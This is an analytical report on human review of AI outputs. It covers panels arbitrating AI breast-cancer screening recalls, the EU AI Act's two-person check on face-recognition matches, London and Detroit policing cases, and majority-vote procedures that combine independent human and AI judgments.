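A forecast that ignored the panels would have greatly overstated the gain in cancer detection. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same AI on 115,973 women from five NHS services, including Warren's two centres. They calculated that, before arbitration, replacing the second reader with the AI would raise cancer detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate all recalls. In those two centres, the gain was 17% before the panels met and less than 3% afterwards.

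The panels caught most of the AI's false recalls, overruling 2,307 of 3,124 (74%). The groups that discussed COMPAS predictions rejected only 32% of the wrong ones, although the panels had an easier task because the first reader had usually already disagreed with the AI. Some of the remaining false recalls probably never reached a panel, since centre 1 recalled women without arbitration when the first reader and the AI agreed.

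The panels also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, about 21% of those it had correctly recommended recalling. They overruled it on 13 (4%) of the roughly 332 cancers it flagged that the original screening had also found, but on 80 (76%) of the roughly 105 it flagged that were found only later. They overruled about the same share of its false recalls (74%), so on this evidence they could not tell the AI's early detections from its false alarms.

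### False recalls removed per cancer lost

Arbitration exists to trade a few cancers for many false recalls, so the terms of the trade matter more than either number alone.

| | First reader and AI | Two human readers |
|---|---|---|
| False recalls removed by the panels | 3,900 | 2,300 |
| Cancers lost | 117 | 56 |
| False recalls removed per cancer lost | 33 | 42 |
| The same, counting only cancers that surfaced later | 42 | 78 |

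Of the 117 lost cancers, the AI had flagged 93, and only the first reader had flagged the other 24 or so. The panels in the AI arm removed about 1,500 more false recalls than the human arm did but lost 61 more cancers, or one extra cancer for every 25 extra false recalls removed.

Panels also miss cancers when no AI is involved. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women screened in Norway by two human readers. Consensus meetings dismissed 30,242 examinations, and 394 of the women dismissed were later found to have cancer, 117 of them between screenings. That is one later cancer for every 76 correct dismissals, close to the 78 for human readers in London. The match is partly luck, since the Norwegian follow-up was shorter and about a fifth of the women had no next screening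 on record. Still, it suggests that Warren's panels behaved much like real ones when they had only human opinions to settle.

The women whom the Norwegian meetings dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women both readers had cleared. Their interval cancers were no milder than other women's. Half were at least 20 millimetres across, and 42% had reached the lymph nodes. A false recall does much less harm than a missed cancer, because it typically ends after extra imaging. In a Stockholm trial of AI reading, 1,716 women returned to the hospital after a consensus discussion, and only 414 of them needed a biopsy.

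### The 93 overruled cancers

For 84 of the 93 women, specialists had recorded where the cancer was, so Warren and colleagues could check the AI's boxes against it:

- In 24 women, the boxes marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20 women, they marked the cancer but also at least one harmless area.
- In four women with more than one cancer, they marked one and missed another.
- In 36 women, they missed the cancer.

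The 36 women in the last group are hard to classify as false overrides. The AI was correct to recommend recalling them, but it marked the wrong spot, and a panel that examined that spot and found it harmless had judged it correctly. Leaving these women out raises the number of false recalls removed per cancer lost from 33 to 48, although there is no matching correction for the human arm. Still, a recall can succeed even if the AI's box is misplaced, because further imaging of the correct breast might well reveal the cancer. Kelly and colleagues found that when the AI flagged an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time and the exact spot 58% of the time.

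False boxes may have made the correct ones less convincing, because a reader who has just dismissed one box as a harmless calcium deposit has less reason to believe the next. Women whose correctly marked cancers were overruled had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

Earlier images probably mattered more. About 75% of the women for whom the panels overruled the AI had images from a previous screening, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The readers said these images had changed their decision in about two thirds of the overruled cases that had them. The AI does not compare new images with earlier ones, so the panels had relevant information that it lacked, which is normally a good reason to have people review a machine. An area that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, and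 this rule helped the panels dismiss hundreds of false alarms. But a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged, and the same rule would then have led them to dismiss it.

The earlier images cannot fully explain why panels overruled cancers. Readers said the images had changed their decision in 60% of all AI-arm arbitrations that included them, which is only a little lower than the figure for overruled cancers.

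The readers were "very" or "somewhat" dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the overruled cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. This is weak evidence about why they overruled it, because people who have just rejected a recommendation will usually say they were unhappy with it. The survey at the end is more informative. Of the 21 readers who replied, 15 chose "somewhat trusted", the second-lowest of five options. Twelve said the AI flagged too many calcium deposits, and twelve said it was unreliable when earlier images existed.

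Only one of the 22 readers had worked with AI before. Their training included a ten-minute video and 100 example cases with the answers, but they got no feedback on outcomes during the arbitrations. Readers who regularly learned which of the findings they dismissed turned out to be cancers might get better at judging which of the AI's boxes to trust.

### Could the panels have recalled these women?

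Knowing that a woman later had cancer makes the early signs look clearer than they were. However, there is little doubt that the signs were visible for 13 of the 93 women, because the NHS had recalled them after the same mammogram and found the cancer. A different panel had therefore looked at the same images and decided correctly.

The other 80 are harder to judge. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists to reread Swiss mammograms of women who had later developed interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones. The radiologists did not know which women had cancer or where it was. Of the 119 cancers with complete results, they judged 37 (31%) suspicious enough for further tests. In the remaining 82, they saw no abnormality that would have justified a recall.

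A cancer that an AI has flagged is more likely to be visible than the average interval cancer. A different AI scored 30 of the 119 Swiss mammograms at 50 or more out of 100, and the radiologists had judged 19 of those 30 suspicious. If the London cases were similar, panels could have recalled about six in ten of the interval cancers the AI flagged. But the Swiss threshold was looser. In that study, 13% of women without cancer scored 50 or more, while the AI in London wrongly flagged 7%.

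*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) reports a similar review of 46 interval cancers in women screened with tomosynthesis, a newer technique that images the breast in layers. Radiologists classified eight of the cancers as plainly missed and ten as showing slight but significant signs, which together make up 39%. An AI marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11.

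Reviews of this kind probably exaggerate what a working panel could have done, because reviewers become more suspicious when a set contains many cancers. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, measured this with 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The original screening had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy ones. When radiologists reread the set for the study, without AI, they recalled 81% of the women with cancer but also 33% of the healthy ones, which is more than any screening service could recall.

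The panels also have to judge each box without knowing how the others will turn out. They overruled 2,400 of the AI's recommendations to recall, and 93 of those women had cancer, or one in 26, compared with one in five of the women recalled in the AI arm. Recalling everyone the panels dismissed would therefore have found too few cancers per recall by the service's ordinary standard. A more realistic aim would be to pick out the stronger cases for recall within that group, starting with the 24 women in whom the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.

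### Cases that only the AI flagged

Panels in the ScreenTrustCAD trial ruled on an AI's findings while the women were waiting for their results, whereas Warren's panels worked outside their normal hours on cases whose outcome they could not affect. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe how two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion between two radiologists, who could then see the AI's scores and markings.

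A follow-up analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, sorted 5,489 of these discussions by who had raised the alarm.

| Who flagged the case | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
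| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Dembrower and colleagues suggest that panels tended to dismiss the AI's flags because they knew that two colleagues had found nothing. Two negative readings do make cancer less likely, but cases flagged by only one radiologist also had two negative readings out of three. The panels recalled those women three times as often, yet found fewer than half as many cancers among them. They also recalled more women when two radiologists had flagged a case than when a radiologist and the AI had, although the second group contained far more cancers. The panels evidently gave a colleague's suspicion more weight than the AI's, and the results did not justify this.

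This does not prove that the panels dismissed many cancers among the AI's flags. They chose 86 of 1,886 cases, presumably the most suspicious, and the 1,800 they dismissed may have contained very few cancers. Only follow-up of the women whose cases were dismissed can settle that, and the researchers planned to look for interval cancers among them.

The trial also shows how much a human first reading adds. If the hospital had used only the AI's reading to choose cases for discussion, it would have found 246 cancers with 861 recalls. Adding one radiologist's reading raised this to 261 cancers with 1,556 recalls, or 46 more recalls for each extra cancer. Two radiologists without the AI would have found 250 cancers with 1,629 recalls. The comparison makes the AI-only option look somewhat better than it is, because the panels still knew what the radiologists had thought.

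Two later studies also let panels rule on cases that human readers had passed as normal. In the Aberdeen study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) hid the AI's opinion until the normal process had finished. Two or three senior readers then reviewed every woman whom the AI would have recalled but the NHS had not. In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added the AI to the usual two readers for 15,356 women, and any case given its highest risk score went to the consensus meeting. The table covers only cases that, without the AI, would not have reached a panel or would have ended without a recall.

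| Study | Cases reviewed because of the AI | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 10 |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 8 |
| Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 12 |

The German meetings recalled about four times as large a share of cases as the other panels but found hardly more cancers per case. This suggests that the Swedish and Scottish panels missed few cancers by dismissing so many cases, at least among cancers that further tests could have confirmed at the time. However, the numbers of cancers are small, and the studies used different AI systems and thresholds.

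In Aberdeen, a researcher timed the reviews with a stopwatch. The panels settled 63% of the cases within 30 seconds and recalled fewer than 1% of those women. They recalled 17% of the women whose cases took one to two minutes. Their most common reason for dismissing a finding, given in 54% of cases, was that the area looked the same as at the previous screening. The service had told the panels to recall women even for subtle changes, so the low recall rate did not come from strict instructions about whom to recall.

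In ordinary arbitration, the arbitrator had already decided against recalling four of the 11 women with cancer in Aberdeen. The AI's flags gave the service a chance to correct those decisions. This is a benefit of having a reviewer that makes different mistakes, even if the panels reject its advice 96% of the time.

How much a lost cancer matters depends on its type. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in Germany were of a slower-growing type, and Lehnen and colleagues say some might never have harmed the woman. The AI missed 13 cancers that human readers found, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. Kelly and colleagues classed 93% of the extra cancers the AI found as high-risk, but their definition included every invasive cancer, so it would have covered the nine German ones.

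### When readers see the AI's answer first

In the studies above, human readers did their first readings without seeing the AI's answer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also tested showing it from the start. Six weeks after rereading the 758 mammograms unaided, the same radiologists read them again with the AI's scores and markings on the screen, both individually and in the consensus discussion.

| Who decides | Cancers recalled or flagged (of 379) | False alarms (of 379) |
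|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 261 | 15 |
| Two readers and a panel, without AI | 307 | 124 |
| Two readers and a panel, with AI | 284 | 53 |

With the AI, the group missed 39 cancers it had found unaided and found 16 it had previously missed. In individual readings, radiologists dropped a flag 168 times and added one only six times. About a third of the dropped flags, 57, were on women with cancer. Radiologists dropped flags because a low AI score reassured them about areas they had first found suspicious. Consensus discussions could not fully correct this, since a case that neither reader flags never reaches the panel, and the panel sees the same low score.

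Only three radiologists took part, and half of the women had cancer, so the size of the effect will not carry over to ordinary screening, but its direction fits the other evidence. Warren's panels tended to reject findings that only the AI had flagged, and the radiologists in this study tended to accept the AI's judgment when it flagged nothing. Both tendencies reduce false alarms but also cause cancers to be missed.

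Other ways of showing the AI's findings to readers have worked better. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes a large German project with a "safety net" that prompted radiologists to look again when they had judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 prompts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 24% of the prompts ended in a recall and 9% in a diagnosis, compared with 4.6% and 1% of the AI-only flags in Stockholm.

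The threshold explains part of the difference. The German prompts appeared in only 0.9% of examinations, whereas the AI alone flagged 3.4% in Stockholm, so each prompt was more likely to be right. Each prompt also went first to the radiologist who had just passed the images. If she accepted it, the consensus meeting had a colleague's suspicion to consider as well as the AI's finding, and the Stockholm results suggest that panels give a colleague's suspicion a lot of weight.

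Sweden's MASAI trial is the strongest test so far of AI in screening, because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard reading. The AI sorted mammograms into those for one reader and those for two, and showed its markings to the readers. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found with standard reading, with 44% less reading and no significant rise in false positives. Interval cancers fell by 12%, which could still be due to chance. Human readers therefore accepted the extra detections in MASAI, unlike most of those in London, but the trial changed several things at once and cannot show which made the difference.

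### Less reading and more arbitration

Replacing the second reader with the AI halved the number of human readings in Warren's study, from 91,204 to 45,602. The reduction was 46% after accounting for the women whose images the AI could not process, who would still need two human readers. Arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283.

More than two thirds of the increase came from centre 1, where arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. At centre 2 they rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125. Centre 2 already arbitrated every case that either reader flagged, so it started from a much higher number. Kelly and colleagues add that second readers at both centres could see the first reader's decision, so they probably agreed with it more often than the AI did, which could not see it.

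To estimate the net saving, Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes five times as much staff time as a single reading. They report savings of 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. These percentages appear to leave out the time that the centres were already spending on arbitration. At centre 1, the AI saves 23,019 readings and adds 1,267 arbitrations, so the net saving is

23,019 − 5 × 1,267 = 16,684 readings.

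That is 36% of the 46,038 original readings, but 33% of the total workload once the 891 original arbitrations are included. The same correction lowers centre 2's saving from 44% to 34%. Kelly and colleagues, who did count existing arbitrations, found a 32% saving for their five services.

The assumption that an arbitration takes as long as five readings is rough, but the saving at centre 1 would disappear only if an arbitration took as long as 18. In Aberdeen, a single reading normally takes 30 to 60 seconds and an arbitration one to two minutes, or about as much staff time as four readings if two people take part. Reviews of cases that only the AI had flagged were mostly quicker. The saving may still be hard to use if a centre lets radiographers do ordinary readings but needs senior radiologists for arbitration, because the radiologists would have more work than before.

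Using AI as a third reader does not reduce the number of readings. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the AI led to ten extra cancers being detected, but it also increased the number of cases at consensus meetings by 61%, from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls by 22%.

The panels' workload also depends on the AI's recall threshold, which can go out of date. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at two London services in 2023 and 2024, with thresholds they had set on images from about 2016. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines were one likely cause. The researchers raised the thresholds after about two weeks, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Even with well-chosen thresholds, 93% of the cases that Warren's panels arbitrated were of women without cancer. A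 surge of false flags would make the few real cancers even harder to find.

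## Two-person confirmation of face-recognition matches

The breast-screening panels discussed each case and reached a joint decision. For some face-recognition systems, the European Union's AI Act instead requires two people to check each match separately, and both must confirm it before anyone acts on it.

### What Article 14(5) requires

The rule covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by comparing their faces, voices or other bodily features with a database, usually from a distance and without their active involvement. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

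The European Commission's *Biometrics* includes in the category, for example, a stadium's search of its camera footage for an offender after an incident. It excludes face checks at the gate to keep out banned fans, because visitors actively step in front of the camera. The European Commission's *Recital 17* also excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

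The two-person requirement applies to policing, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception could exempt the uses in which a false match does the most harm. Police searching for a suspect might not need two people to confirm each match, even though a broadcaster using face recognition to find politicians in its archive would.

The rule does not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the date now given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The amending law, also published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

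### Why "separately" matters more than "two"

As with BaFin's two votes on a loan approval, either person can stop a match, so two independent people who each catch half of the false matches catch 75% together. Now suppose that the second person sees the first person's approval and copies it 80% of the time. She then adds only five percentage points, and the pair catches 55%. If everyone further down the line behaves as she does, the share of false matches that gets through n people is

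0.5 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

On these figures, eight people signing in turn would catch 76%, about as many as two people working separately.

Article 14 does not explain what "separately" means. It could mean that each person must decide before seeing the other's answer, or only that two people must each enter a confirmation. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the explanatory text that accompanies the Act, is compatible with the looser reading. It states that one of the two can be the person operating the system, that the check should not cause unnecessary delay, and that it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically.

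A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), tells organisations to have a procedure for separate verification, but it does not say that the second person must be unaware of the first person's answer. In the Berlin experiments, whether second checkers slackened depended on whether they knew that answer.

### Police teams in London

The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but London's Metropolitan Police had already tried team review of face-recognition matches. Between 2016 and 2019 it ran ten trials in which cameras scanned passers-by and software compared their faces with those on a watchlist. If two faces were similar enough, the software sent an alert to a control room, often in a van. Officers there, usually more than one, compared the pictures and radioed a description to colleagues on the street if they found the match credible.

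*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six trials, which researchers observed from start to finish. The table leaves out four alerts that either came before the teams were ready or repeated an earlier match.

| Trial | Alerts | Judged not credible | People stopped | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, two trials in 2018 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
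| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| **Total** | **42** | **16** | **22** | **8** |

Officers judged 26 alerts credible but lost four of the people flagged in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist. Even if all 16 alerts they rejected were false, the teams caught at most 16 of 30 false alerts, or 53%.

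Officers accepted the first seven alerts, only one of which was correct. In an early briefing, an officer had described the system as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. Officers first rejected an alert when the software matched a passer-by with a picture of a much older woman, and from then on they rejected nearly half of the alerts. Seeing the software make mistakes apparently made them more willing to overrule it, though the locations, watchlists and equipment also changed.

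The teams combined their opinions in a way that favoured a stop. When officers in the van disagreed about one woman in Romford, they decided to intervene whenever opinion was split. This policy reverses the EU rule and would cut the share of false matches caught by two independent officers from 75% to 25%.

Separate judgments did not help under that policy. In Romford, street officers' handheld devices received each alert at the same time as the team in the van, so the two groups could assess it in parallel. The street officers never rejected a match that the van team had accepted, but they frequently stopped people whom the van team had rejected or was still discussing. The devices also showed possible matches below the threshold used in the van.

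In five cases across the trials, an officer in the van rejected a match but a colleague stopped the person anyway. Two of these people were on the watchlist and three had been misidentified, including a 14-year-old schoolboy whom five plainclothes officers surrounded and led by the wrists into a side street. Requiring both officers to confirm a match would have prevented the three mistaken stops but also the two arrests. Since officers in the van wrongly rejected those two matches, some of the 16 people whom officers let pass may also have been wanted.

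Time pressure made careful review harder. In Stratford, street officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person walked past them within seconds. Elsewhere, officers in the van sometimes radioed a description before they had decided, to gain time. Each time, someone tried to stop the person, even if the officers in the van later rejected the match.

Fussey and Murray list the similarity score of each alert in the last four trials, so the officers' decisions can be compared with the software alone. The threshold was 0.55, and the officers' decisions led to 17 stops, of which eight were correct matches. At a threshold just above 0.60, the software would have produced seven alerts. Six of these were correct, and officers rejected the seventh. The stricter threshold would thus have prevented all nine mistaken stops but missed two correct matches. Changing the threshold might have prevented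 more errors than the review team did, although a good threshold is easy to pick in hindsight from so few cases.

### London's figures up to 2026

The police now use the technology far more, and the alerts are much more accurate. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the system wrongly flagged ten people in the same period, eight of them black. Officers did not stop four of these people, and they arrested none of the ten because of the false alert.

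In 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reported a total of more than 2,100 arrests using the technology. It also reported 12 false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in the previous year, or about one in 250,000. The total includes arrests from a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests in 24 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The British Transport Police had poorer results at London stations, where they scanned over 330,000 faces and got no correct alerts and one false one, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

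Mistaken stops seem to have fallen because the software improved, not because officers reviewed its matches better. If officers let four of the ten wrongly flagged people pass because they doubted the match, they caught 40% of the false alerts, no better than in the early trials. Ten cases are too few to measure a catch rate, but they are enough to show that the software accounts for most of the fall. As errors become rarer, an officer may work for months without seeing one, and the Berlin experiments suggest that people check less carefully when a system is this reliable.

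### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Police also use face recognition after a crime, to search a database for a face from a recording. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in October 2018. He was innocent but spent about 30 hours in custody. Kashmir Hill described the case in the New York Times in June 2020, and Williams's lawsuit against the city later provided more information. Several people had approved a step that led to his arrest.

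| Who | What they saw | What they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Image examiner at the state police | A still from the shop's video and the database photos that the software returned | Sending on Williams's old driving-licence photo as a lead |
| Detective | The examiner's report, which warned that it was not grounds for arrest | Putting the photo in a line-up of six |
| Security contractor for the shop | The six photos and the shop's video, but never the theft itself | Identifying Williams as the thief |
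| Prosecutor and magistrate | The detective's written request | A warrant for his arrest |

The computer match and the witness both rested on the same video, though they seemed to be two separate pieces of evidence by the time the request reached the magistrate. The software had searched for a man who looked like the thief, so the line-up contained one lookalike and five other men. Somebody comparing them with the video would probably have picked the lookalike whether or not he was guilty. Williams's lawyers also alleged that the request did not make clear that the witness had only watched a recording.

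Each person had some reason to think another had done the real checking. The examiner was only supplying a lead for the detective to investigate, and the detective could treat the line-up as that investigation. The contractor might reasonably have assumed that the police had other grounds for including Williams, and the magistrate had a witness's identification. Nobody established where Williams had been at the time of the theft. He later found a video he had posted from his car at about that time, on his way home from work.

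Adding another examiner would not have solved this. A 2019 Detroit policy required a second examiner and a supervisor to confirm a lead. Yet in February 2023, the city's police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Again, police had put a face-recognition lead in a photo line-up, and the victim had picked her.

The rules that followed covered the evidence police need as well as how many people must sign off. In August 2023, Detroit's police chief barred officers from putting images found by face recognition into line-ups and required two captains to review warrants in cases that had used it. The settlement of Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 prohibits arrests based only on a face-recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before holding a line-up, police need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect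 to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain a warrant.

### How a machine's verdict affects face matching

Experiments help explain why careful people can still confirm a false match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some pairs carried a label giving an earlier decision about whether they showed the same person. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, but did not make the volunteers any worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. Privacy SOS gives the example of a volunteer who moves from "I am not sure" to being somewhat certain that the faces match.

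Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates these two effects. In this theory, a viewer judges how similar two faces are and calls them the same person if the perceived similarity exceeds some threshold. The label shifts the threshold without changing how similar the faces seem, so telling officers to concentrate harder may not help much.

In an invented example, a reviewer who sees no label rejects 84% of false matches and accepts 84% of correct ones. Suppose the label "same person" lowers her threshold for accepting a match by half a standard deviation. She now accepts 93% of correct matches but rejects only 69% of false ones. If two such reviewers work separately and both must confirm a match, the results are as follows:

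| Reviewers | False matches that get through | Correct matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One, no label | 16% | 84% |
| Two, no label | 2.5% | 71% |
| Two, both see the label | 9.5% | 87% |

With the label, nearly four times as many false matches get past the pair, but the pair still does better than one reviewer without a label. Real pairs would probably gain less from a second reviewer, because a search through a large database picks out people who look alike, and the faces that fool one reviewer are likely to fool the other.

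A person and a machine can also do worse together than the machine alone. In experiments reported in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) found that advice from a simulated face-recognition system improved people's accuracy, but never to the level of the system itself. They then made the system err only on pairs of faces that more than 89% of people had judged correctly unaided. Participants still often failed to correct these errors, and the difficulty of the photographs cannot explain why. They also overruled many of the system's correct answers.

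People tend to overlook face identity mismatches when they are rare, as they are at a passport desk. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (Mueller, 2024) found that a machine's advice can help people notice these mismatches but can also sway their judgment.

Phillips and colleagues (2018) got much better results by combining opinions that people and algorithms had formed separately. Individual accuracy in the study ranged from near guessing to 100%, according to UNSW (2018), the Australian university where one of the researchers worked. Combining several examiners' opinions was more accurate and less variable than relying on one. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm gave the best results.

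Carragher and Hancock's results appear to conflict with those of Phillips and colleagues because the two studies combined human and machine judgments differently. Carragher and Hancock's participants saw the machine's answer and decided how much weight to give it. Phillips and colleagues averaged ratings that the examiner and the algorithm had made independently, so the algorithm could not influence the examiner. Averaging also preserves degrees of confidence, which are lost when two people each sign yes or no. The study by Phillips and colleagues therefore supports independent judgment, but it did not test the two-signature rule that the AI Act prescribes.

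### How much independence the rule secures

Article 14(5) improves on London's practice because one doubtful reviewer can prevent a stop. If regulators read "separately" strictly, it would also protect the second reviewer from the first one's influence, but the text does not settle whether they should. The article does nothing to protect either reviewer from the system's influence, since both know they are checking a match the system has found.

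Under the loose reading, the examiner and the detective in Detroit could each have compared the still with the licence photo and recorded their approval. Two trained people would then have confirmed the match, and Williams could still have been arrested. The settlement's requirement for evidence from outside the face search would have been a better safeguard, because two reviewers can work independently and still be misled by the same picture.

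The logs mentioned in Recital 73 would not show whether the second person studied the faces afresh or saw a colleague's "yes" and agreed, since either could produce two approvals a minute apart. To show that the checks were separate, the log would also have to record what each person could see when they decided. Whether an approval involved enough thought to count legally as human involvement is a different question.

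## Changing who speaks first and who disagrees

Two reviewers who confirm a face-recognition match under Article 14(5) both know the system's answer before they compare the faces. Organisations can instead have people record a judgment before the AI system's answer counts, or have a whole committee decide before it sees that answer. They can also assign someone to object, or have members vote in private. Researchers have tried all of these arrangements, though often with individuals instead of groups.

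### Combining judgments made separately

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and an AI system judge a case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. The outcome is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

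Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure, rather than running it live, using ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting re-arrest. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI, and worked out what the three would have decided. They then compared the accuracy of these decisions with that of people who saw the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves.

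The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. When the AI explained its advice, the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three.

The advantage came from how each method settles disagreements. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they mostly kept their own and were poor at telling good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes in which it was right.

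Tiebreakers were much less useful when the AI was wrong. They rejected its answer in only 47% of those disputes, whereas people who saw the advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Across all the cases the AI got wrong, the tree was right 11.9 percentage points less often than people with advice and 17.2 points less often than people with no AI. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those cases the tree was right 10.4 points more often than people with advice. A bank that wants review mainly to catch the AI system's errors would catch fewer of them with the tree.

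### A worked example

Let p be the probability that a person is right and a the probability that the AI is right. If nobody's errors are related, the tree is right with probability

pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with her, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it.

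Suppose the bank's AI system is right on 90% of files and each loan officer, judging alone, on 80%. Out of 1,000 files, the first officer and the system are both right on 720. Only the officer is right on 80, and the second officer, who breaks ties, supports her on 64 of them. Only the system is right on 180, and the second officer supports it on 144. The tree is right on 928 files, and the second officer has to read only the 260 on which the first officer and the system disagree.

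| Who decides | AI errors caught (of 100) | Correct advice overruled (of 900) | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One officer who never sees the AI answer | 80 | 180 | 200 |
| One officer who judges first, then sees the AI answer | 64 | 118.8 | 154.8 |
| Tree, unrelated errors | 64 | 36 | 72 |
| Tree, tiebreaker performs as in the ten datasets | 37.6 | 52.2 | 114.6 |

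The third row assumes the officer switches as often as people in the datasets did, and the last row uses the tiebreakers' measured rates of 71% and 47%. The last row is worse than the one above it because people and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard, so a tiebreaker is often wrong when the AI is. At those rates, the tree still beats an officer with advice but no longer beats the AI alone. The rates are averages from other tasks, so a real bank could do better or worse.

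Part of the gain may also come from having another person. The tree needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the people who saw advice worked alone. Berger and colleagues did not test the tree against two people who had both seen the advice, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from independence and how much from a second opinion.

### Where the method fails

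Rearranging the formula gives two limits. With unrelated errors, the tree beats one unaided person only if the AI is right more than half the time. It beats the AI alone only if a is below

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

This limit is 94% for officers who are right 80% of the time. It falls to 52% for people who are right 51% of the time, so almost any useful AI system would do better without them.

One dataset came close to that second case. People trying to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. The formula gives about 69% for the tree, because two people who are guessing will both be wrong on about a quarter of the cases and outvote the AI. All three of the results in which an AI that explained its advice did better than the tree came from this dataset. The tree would also have been a poor choice for the COMPAS cases that online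 groups discussed. Unaided people were right 47.5% of the time and COMPAS 56.7%, so the formula gives 51% for the tree, while the groups reached 57.8% by talking.

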